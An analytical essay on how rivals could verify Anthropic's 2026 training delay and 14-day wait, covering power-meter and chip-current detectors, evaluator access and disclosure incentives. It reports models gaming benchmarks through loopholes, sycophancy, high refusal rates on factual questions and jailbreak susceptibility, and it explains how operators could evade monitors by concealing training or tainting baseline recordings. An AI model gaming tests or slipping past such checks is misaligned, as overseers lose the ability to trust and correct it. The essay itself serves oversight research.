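Outsiders may be able to recognise training from the way it draws electricity. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate together, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange their results, which takes less. The cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no regular cycle like this because the mix of requests keeps changing.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre and tried to detect this beat from a single meter for the whole site. Real training runs speed up and slow down as parts overheat or networks clog, so their method tracks the beat as it drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

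The simulated site also had several small training jobs behind the same meter, as a company that pauses only its largest run would. Against the best concealment method the researchers tried, the detector missed up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day it still caught at least 87% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale experiments, hiding a run this way took 93–267% more computing power to train an equally good model. A company that cheated might therefore escape detection but lose much of the benefit.

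If those daily rates held in practice, one clean day would raise the rival's confidence from 40% to about 84%. But a good meter is of limited use without a good list of sites. If only half of the companies faking a pause trained at a site with a meter, about 57% of fakes would pass (0.5 × 13% + 0.5 × 100%), and the rival's confidence would reach only 54%.

All of this evidence comes from simulated power traces. The method detects a regular cycle in power use, so other work with a similar cycle can produce a false positive. The simulation also leaves out reinforcement learning, which a pretraining pause allows, so it is unclear whether a meter could distinguish a large reinforcement learning run from pretraining.

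A sensor on each chip gives more detail. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. He recorded the current while the chip read prompts, generated text and sat idle, fitted a statistical model to those recordings, and used it to flag anything that looked different. This approach has the advantage of needing no examples of forbidden work. Some earlier detectors, which had learned from examples of training, caught as little as 43% of training when it was disguised in a way those examples didn't include.

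On one chip running a small model, Kimpson's method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among normal work on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once.

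The method also depends on the original recordings. If they leave out some permitted activity, the monitor raises constant alarms, so inspectors know that something is wrong. But if the operator includes some training in the recordings, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of trouble. This is a problem for a partial pause like Anthropic's, because smaller research projects may well involve training, and recordings that include them might teach the monitor to accept it. Developers could instead reserve some chips for inference and monitor those, while inspectors check the research chips by other means.

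### Re-running declared work

Inspectors can check a workload register by rerunning parts of the jobs it lists. The company records the code, data and results of each job. Inspectors choose some entries at random, rerun parts of them in a data centre that both sides trust, and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart treat this as an important way to confirm that a declared workload took place.

Inspectors don't need to repeat very much of the company's recorded work. If a company has disguised a secret run as other work and 10% of its entries are false, a check of one random entry has a 90% chance of missing them. Eleven independent checks would all miss with probability 0.9¹¹, or about 31%, which is just good enough for the rival that starts at 40%. This method can't detect work that the company never recorded, so inspectors also need to count chips. They also need a trusted data centre,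 which two rivals would have to agree on before the pause ended.

A company can use a cryptographic fingerprint to show that it hasn't changed a document since a given date. The fingerprint is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the string. If a company publishes the fingerprint of its training schedule in October and the schedule itself in January, others can confirm that it did not rewrite the schedule in between, though they can't tell whether the company ever meant to follow it.

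A company could use a similar trick to show that a run began no earlier than a certain date. Pretraining starts from random numbers. If the company derives them from a public lottery drawn on 1 January, and inspectors re-run parts of the training to confirm that the finished model was trained from those numbers, the run cannot have started in December. The company might still have spent December training a different model and used it to write training data for the January one.

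### Chips that cannot train

A company could also set up its chips so that a large training run would be too slow to be practical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into small groups and restricting the flow of data between them. Chips in a large run have to exchange a lot of data, and narrow links between groups would slow this down. Inference can often continue, since a group can answer a request by itself and send out only the answer. Inspectors would then check the links rather than what the chips are computing. A small training job could still fit within one group, and new training methods that need less communication would weaken the restriction.

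Other proposals involve new hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that produce verifiable records of their workloads without revealing the contents. If the records cover a data centre's entire capacity and show no run above a certain size, the company has proved that none took place there. The Berkeley professors would go further and switch chip production to designs that can run approved models but cannot practically train new ones. Either plan would take years and considerable international cooperation, so neither could have helped with a delay from November to January.

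### Insiders and investors

One of the two checks available straight away was the chance that somebody inside would talk. When a reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be a public relations exercise, another replied that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic were secretly racing ahead. If 200 employees knew of a secret run and each had an independent 1% chance of speaking out, it would stay secret only 13% of the time. But the chances aren't independent, because the same loyalty, shareholdings and fear of dismissal may keep everybody quiet. Whistleblowers are also better at exposing a clear lie than a flattering description. An employee who knows that the run was never going to start in November may not think it scandalous to call it delayed.

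The other check was Anthropic's prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to investors before selling them shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that, according to the filing, Anthropic delayed pretraining a new "frontier" base model by more than a month to better protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

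This disclosure is stronger evidence than an essay because a prospectus carries legal liability. It is narrower, though, because it gave theft as the reason for the delay, while Amodei later gave alignment as a reason too.

### What a check can give away

A complete workload register would be valuable to a competitor because it would show how large a company's next models are, which methods it is trying and how much capacity it devotes to research. Re-running jobs is even more intrusive because code and data have to leave the company's own systems.

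Anthropic was delaying the run partly to make its weights harder to steal, and that work is particularly difficult for outsiders to check safely. Mathur reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. A detailed account of what it still had to fix would let outsiders judge whether it was ready to resume, but it would also help thieves. Giving inspectors access to the restricted clusters would also give foreign intelligence services more people to bribe or impersonate.

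Some methods expose less than others. A power meter outside the building has no access to code or weights, although it may reveal how busy the site is. An intermediary could examine the full records and tell rivals only whether the company had passed, but the rivals would then have to trust the intermediary.

These burdens make a refusal hard to interpret. With the payoffs used earlier, a sincere company gains 2 by winning its rival's trust, so it will refuse any inspection if its losses from disruption and exposed secrets would exceed 2. An exploiter may refuse because it has something to hide. Rivals can learn more from a refusal if the inspection is discreet and places little burden on the company. The ongoing burden of monitoring also limits how long an agreement can last.

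### The date nobody outside saw

None of these methods can show what Anthropic would have done otherwise. The blog Tech Trenches makes this objection most forcefully. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that the run was planned to start in November, and will have only its word for when it does start. Anthropic also judges when its own security and alignment are good enough. The same reader who suspected a public relations exercise suggested a more innocent possibility, that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be turning to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

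Training schedules slip for ordinary reasons. In 2024, Anthropic said it would release Claude 3.5 Opus "later this year" and then quietly removed the promise from its website, as Understanding AI noted. Chip supply could also explain the timing of a run. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic expected SpaceXAI to finish delivering a very large block of rented capacity in December 2026. No public information connects those chips to the next model, but a company expecting them might have had its own reasons to start a big run in January.

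The best reply starts with the date of the prospectus, which Anthropic filed on 26 October, before the planned start in November. If the prospectus refers to the same delay, as Tech Trenches believes, the company cannot have made up the story afterwards to excuse a late start. Tech Trenches accepts that the legal risk of a false prospectus makes it likely that the schedule really changed. Anthropic also reassigned many of its technical staff, which would be an expensive way to make an ordinary gap between runs look like a pause. Still, it could have known by October that the run would be late and given a reason that sounded respectable.

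How much the disclosure helps a rival depends on what the rival wants to know. Suppose the rival sees a 40% chance that Anthropic gave something up, a 40% chance that the run would have been late anyway, and a 20% chance that Anthropic is secretly pretraining. Suppose also that nine out of ten companies that were secretly pretraining would be unwilling to lie in a prospectus. The disclosure then cuts the 20% to 2%, so the remaining possibilities add up to 82%. The chance that Anthropic made a real sacrifice rises only from 40% to 40/82, or about 49%, but the chance that it is not secretly pretraining rises from 80% to 80/82, or about 98%.

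A rival that fears falling behind in the next few weeks mostly needs the second figure, and the original date is irrelevant to it. The first figure matters to a rival that wants to know whether Anthropic would hold back even when that hurt Anthropic. A convenient gap is no evidence of this, because an exploiter would take one too. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat the six weeks as proof of sincerity, but it gives little reason to think the delay never happened.

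Anthropic's share price doesn't show how much the company gave up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. That may mean investors didn't see the delay as a great sacrifice, but a major stock index was also adding the company that day, so the rise could reflect purchases by funds that had to follow the index.

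A company could make its next pause easier to check by lodging its training schedule with an outside body, or publishing a fingerprint of it, before it has any delay to announce. Each schedule it kept to would make the next one more believable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, asked for something similar after earlier slowdowns in 2026. He told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

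### The 14-day wait

Amodei announced a second restriction in the same essay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei presents this as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The wait gives people time to study a model before it helps to build the next one. Anthropic had told investors that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

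As an exception, Anthropic can use a model for safety and security research during the 14 days once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend.

The rule sets a precise wait, but the rest of it leaves room for judgement. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and when training is finished. Unless the rule also covers early versions of a model, staff could use one before the wait begins. Safety research is harder to separate from capability research. For example, Anthropic is revising its pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks to improve alignment. If a new model helped with that work, the next model might be both safer and more capable.

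Power readings and chip counts don't help much here, because the same model on the same chips might be doing either kind of research. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei's essay names nobody who will check the 14 days, record which jobs used the new model or publish the record. A log of every job that used the model would be a start, but to judge what the jobs were for, a reviewer would also have to read the code and question the researchers, which would be hard to do from outside the company.

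## Outside evaluators working inside a company

An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. By reading Anthropic's old schedules and questioning its researchers, an evaluator might learn things a power meter can't show, such as whether the delayed run ever had a November start date. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that such reviewers should check whether a company keeps its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He considers them the key to verifying any promise to pace development. Admitting them is the first step of his three-step plan, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for its rivals.

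### What a person inside can find out

Anthropic wrote public and private versions of its August 2026 risk report. In the public version, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

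The difference matters because Anthropic's safety rules depend on such estimates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

People can also notice when information is missing. After the Hugging Face break-in, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI for a planned two-day review. The review took six days over three visits, and OpenAI produced a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

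To check a pause, a reviewer could compare successive versions of the training schedule, see which teams had moved to other work, and ask engineers what they had expected to be doing that month. To check the 14-day wait, the reviewer could pick jobs that used the new model and ask what each job was for. A company could still lie, but it would have to keep its false records consistent and rely on its staff to deceive reviewers they see every day.

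### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so the examiners work on site to spot dangerous risk-taking in time. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company admits the comparison is imperfect.

A large American bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. They have a legal right to see its records, and their agency can order it to change its conduct. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, has only the rights Anthropic agreed to, and can't order the company to do anything. But METR can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners normally keep theirs confidential. Publication is more useful than a private order to a rival deciding whether to hold back, because the rival would never hear about the order.

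Banks also pay for their supervision through compulsory fees, so the examiners' income doesn't depend on any one bank's goodwill. METR instead takes no money from AI companies and is funded by donations from individuals, philanthropies and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR access to models and free use of them, according to its *Featured Research* page.

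That leaves access as the main source of pressure. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Other critics want state regulation instead, and compare the arrangement to accounting, where firms have a record of conflicts of interest. METR's best reply is its record of disagreeing with Anthropic. It wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic gave METR more access later that year.

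Other evaluators may find independence harder to show. Anthropic says evaluators should own no stake in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague. METR had worked with developers for years on much looser terms. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described informal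 tests of models before release and said it did not yet have formal access commitments.

The evaluators still don't have access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (the design of the network itself). Anthropic worries that architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval.

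Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. METR had published its own conditions the day before, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR said its report will describe those limits, in a statement quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

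These terms belong to the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report on that basis. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can criticise. METR has publication rights similar to the middle tier's but much wider access.

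Removing the veto matters even if Anthropic would never have used it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the August report under METR's older terms, which let Anthropic block publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But when a company holds a veto, outsiders see only the reviews it allowed to be published and can't tell how many it blocked.

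### The dispute over who controls the reports

Anthropic did not agree to these terms easily. In September Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one of them said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

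Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not cover all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It did reserve the right to approve reports by new firms while the two sides got used to each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

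If Anthropic did resist, the concession is better evidence of its intentions, because companies are more likely to resist giving up things they value. Resistance would also suggest that the company might one day want that control back. Outside pressure may have helped bring about the concession. More than 200 researchers had signed a public letter demanding that evaluators control their findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation.

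### What OpenAI and the other developers have arranged

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic by giving evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI had already tried a narrower arrangement from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which only a broad summary was made public. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

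On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; the scope of a second assessment is still open |
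| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors can see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This falls well short of METR's October request for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out.

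The restrictions on talking with employees most hinder anyone trying to verify a pause. If an employee approaches Apollo without OpenAI's advance approval, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive discussion. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm. An engineer who knew that a supposedly delayed run had never been scheduled for an earlier date could tell Apollo only with the company's knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

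OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. This reply is reasonable for a pilot, and each of the four studies could be valuable. But Mowshowitz notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the part of an evaluator's job that matters most to a rival.

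The closest counterpart at Google and Meta is less extensive. METR tested internal models at both companies, as well as at Anthropic and OpenAI, for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. SpaceXAI has joined the other large developers in signing a White House accord that calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work.

### What METR's November report told Anthropic's rivals

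From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team interviewed roughly 15 employees and examined data on staffing, computing power and unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems. The study was separate from the embedded team's work, but it gives some idea of the effect a published finding can have.

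METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty, and saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next year. It also listed three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

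A rival would want to know about those three models, none of which the company had released. But the news came less than two months after Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development. A nervous rival might reasonably have concluded that it should speed up, so honest evaluators can damage trust as well as build it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would have shown others how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The redactions are a serious limitation because METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how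 to interpret much of the redacted material, and outsiders cannot try another interpretation.

A rival checking a pause needs much less. METR could confirm that no pretraining run above a stated size had begun by a certain date, and that the September schedule had put the start in November, without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. But the company must first make a promise specific enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies don't generally make safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where the science is young, and a training run's start date is easier to state clearly than a claim about that risk.

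Reviewers' right to publish can matter as much as their access. Suppose again that a rival is 40% sure that a pause is real and will slow down only if it is at least 2/3 sure, and that reviewers would uncover 80% of fakes. Out of 100 such pauses, 40 would be real and 60 fake. If reviewers can always report what they find, only 12 fakes get a clean report, so a clean report makes the rival about 77% sure. If the company can suppress a quarter of the damaging findings, 24 fakes get one, and the rival is only 62.5% sure and keeps racing. METR's right to protest against redactions helps to counter such suppression, because a rival could treat a protest about the training schedule as a failed check.

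### One evaluator in several companies

An evaluator such as METR that works inside several companies can judge them all by the same standard. A company that has hosted METR also knows how thorough it is, and so how much to trust a clean report on a rival. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control over the public report.

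Evaluators can't forget what they have seen, so one who learns at one company that a training method works may unintentionally reveal this at the next by asking better questions about it. The six METR employees at Anthropic work behind an information barrier, so even METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work. According to Reuters, the companies and evaluators have also discussed having company staff watch embedded teams, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Observers would make employees less willing to speak freely. A ban on simultaneous work would be less restrictive if it applied to individuals rather than the whole organisation, since METR could then still compare companies using conclusions that each had cleared for release.

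Outsiders may also try to steal what an evaluator knows, and an evaluator becomes a more attractive target as it serves more companies. METR (2026), in *Update on Security at METR*, disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in May attackers probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

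### Whether six people are enough

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, noting that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He says that six people with an employee's access also receive an employee's volume of documents and will spend most of their time keeping up. AI can help them read, but not yet reliably. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the Hugging Face review, wrote that the AI agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

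Random checks are a partial answer. Suppose the six evaluators each trace three jobs a day during the ten working days of a 14-day wait, for a total of 180, and recognise any breach in those jobs. If 2% of all jobs broke the rule, the chance of missing every breach would be 0.98¹⁸⁰, or about 3%. If only one job in a thousand did, that chance would be about 84%. A small team can therefore catch a routine breach of a clear rule, but it could easily overlook one important exception. Krell's objection is much stronger against a general verdict that a company is safe.

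### If the company ends the access

A company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave, but rivals can treat an early end to access as evidence that it is cheating. Suppose a rival is 80% sure that a company is keeping its promise, and expects 10% of honest companies and 60% of cheating ones to end access early. If the company does end access early, the rival's confidence falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.12), or 40%, and it goes back to racing. So an honest company that wants its rivals to hold back has a good reason to let the evaluators stay. This doesn't work with a six-week engagement, which ends on schedule whether or not the company is honest.

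The risk of losing access can also affect what evaluators write. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that concern about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Employees may be cautious too. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely with METR on that review, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately with outside collaborators. Mowshowitz thinks the dismissals could discourage others from talking, whether or not they were justified.

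A law requiring evaluators, like the one Amodei has proposed, would take the decision about their access away from the company. Until then, a developer could promise to give several months' public notice before ending an evaluator's access, and to let the evaluator keep working and publishing during that time. The developer could break that promise too, but it would find it hard to explain why it had ended access without notice.

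## Sharing safety test results before rivals do

A company can tell outsiders about its safety by publishing the results of its own tests, without letting anyone work in its offices. In November 2026, much of the testing still took place inside the companies, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. But a company that publishes its faults may look worse than rivals that don't disclose theirs.

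### Four things a company can share

| What the company shares | Main cost of sharing it first |
|---|---|
| Results on its own models | Customers and regulators see its faults but not its rivals' |
| The tests themselves | Rivals save the work of designing tests and may train models to pass them |
| Incident reports | Lawsuits and official investigations |
| Results on a rival's models | The rival may answer in kind, and may have to open its own models to a competitor |

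Incident reports carry the most obvious legal risk. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Mandatory reporting would spread this risk more evenly, but existing rules have gaps. Californian officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the European Union, whose rules do not require an independent investigation.

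Testing a rival's models creates risks for both sides. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) points out that a tester could use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A written warning from the tester would also make it harder for the developer to claim it didn't know about a problem if the model later caused harm. The first company to invite such tests would take on a written record of warnings that its rivals had avoided.

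### Why silence can count as bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 why companies may disclose even bad results. In their models, a seller knows its product's quality and can prove it. It may keep quiet but cannot lie. Buyers then treat silence as bad news, because a seller with good news would have shared it.

Suppose four AI companies, A, B, C and D, have risk scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, where 1 is the safest. Outsiders know the four scores but not which company has which, and a company loses one unit of business and goodwill for each point of risk they attribute to it. If every company is silent, outsiders assume that each has the average score, 2.5. A and B do better by publishing. Outsiders can then work out that the other two average 3.5, so C publishes too. D gains nothing by publishing, since outsiders can now infer that its score is 4.

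Now suppose that a company loses 0.6 by publishing, through legal risk and revealed secrets. While everyone is silent, A would gain 1.5 by publishing and B only 0.5, so only A publishes. This raises the average of the silent companies to 3, so B would now gain 1 and publishes too. The average of the remaining two then rises to 3.5. C would gain only 0.5, less than the 0.6 it would lose, so C and D stay silent.

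A's first move therefore changes B's decision, but the two riskiest companies still do not publish their results. To get those results, outsiders have to reduce the cost of publishing below 0.5 or penalise risk more heavily.

### How AI testing differs from the theory

Unlike Grossman and Milgrom's sellers, AI companies can improve their image by choosing what to measure. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published results from 17 benchmarks on rival developers' models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material it was processing, with attackers succeeding within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time. But on another benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes to get a good score in 62.8% of cases, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.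 A company could give a very different impression by publishing only one of these results than by publishing both.

Suppose a risky model has a 20% chance of looking safe on any one test, and the tests are independent. If a company runs ten tests and publishes only the best result, there is an 89% chance that the published result will make the model look safe. A single good result is therefore weaker evidence of safety when readers don't know how many tests the company ran.

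Results from different companies may not be comparable either. Kumari reports that Anthropic argued in a November paper that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how a model behaves over a long conversation. Two companies could publish identical refusal rates for models that behave very differently in practice. A common set of tests would help. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch a joint standards body by early 2027, but without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

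Outsiders also may not know whether a company has a result. The accounting theorist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies with bad news can then hide among companies with no news. Suppose there are 400 companies, 100 with each risk score from 1 to 4, and only half of each group have run the relevant test. Publishing is free. If the companies that found a 1 or a 2 publish it, 300 stay silent. Of these, 200 have no result and average 2.5, while 100 are hiding a 3 or a 4 and average 3.5. The average for all silent companies is about 2.8, so a company with a 3 looks safer if it stays silent. It would publish only if outsiders thought that more than two thirds of companies had run the test.

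A company could make its silence easier to interpret by announcing its tests before it runs them. An embedded evaluator with the right to publish could also reveal that the company was holding back a result.

### What risk reports disclose

In 2026 some companies went beyond individual test results and published risk reports, which explain how dangerous they judge their own models to be and why. Anthropic's August report included sections on automated research, misaligned behaviour when the stakes are high, and chemical and biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and sometimes Google, often reveal things that are alarming or embarrassing for the companies. This is some evidence that the companies are not reporting only good news.

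But he doubts that anyone could specify a report that a company such as xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He notes that even Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's SB 53 that is separate from the policy it actually follows. A company could publish a long but uninformative report and claim credit for openness while avoiding most of its drawbacks.

Vague disclosures let a company mislead without lying, and Milgrom's answer is for readers to assume the worst that the wording allows. For example, a reader who took "less than a factor of two" in Anthropic's August report to mean just under two would have matched the company's private estimate. The approach works less well for redactions, because a reader may not know what the worst possibility is.

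### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic avoided some of these problems in June and early July 2025 by running their own safety tests on each other's models. A company has no incentive to choose tests that make its rival's models look safer than they are. The two also exchanged results before publishing them on the same day in August, so neither had to go first.

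In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half of the exercise. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. They did much of this with an AI auditor built on Claude, which created simulated situations and held long conversations with each model. Claude also scored the conversations, usually without access to the model's name.

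Anthropic's researchers found no egregious misalignment in any model and judged o3 to be at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack, when their instructions encouraged it. All the models except o3 struggled to some extent with sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily).

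OpenAI ran its tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported that both were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them (OpenAI, 2025). They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. The OpenAI models refused less often but made more false statements.

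Each company published some findings that favoured its rival, which makes the results more credible. But both tested only models that were already public, through the interface that paying developers use, with some external safety filters relaxed. Anthropic couldn't run tests that required the private reasoning text of OpenAI's models, while OpenAI could quote Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, a flagship OpenAI model, because it did not work with Anthropic's tools, which were designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using those tools in about 6% of conversations. Neither company claimed to be making an exact comparison.

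The timing also made the exercise less risky for both companies. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1, so each could present the faults as problems it was already fixing. The exchange is good evidence that rivals can cooperate on testing, but weaker evidence that they would publish bad results about a model they were about to launch.

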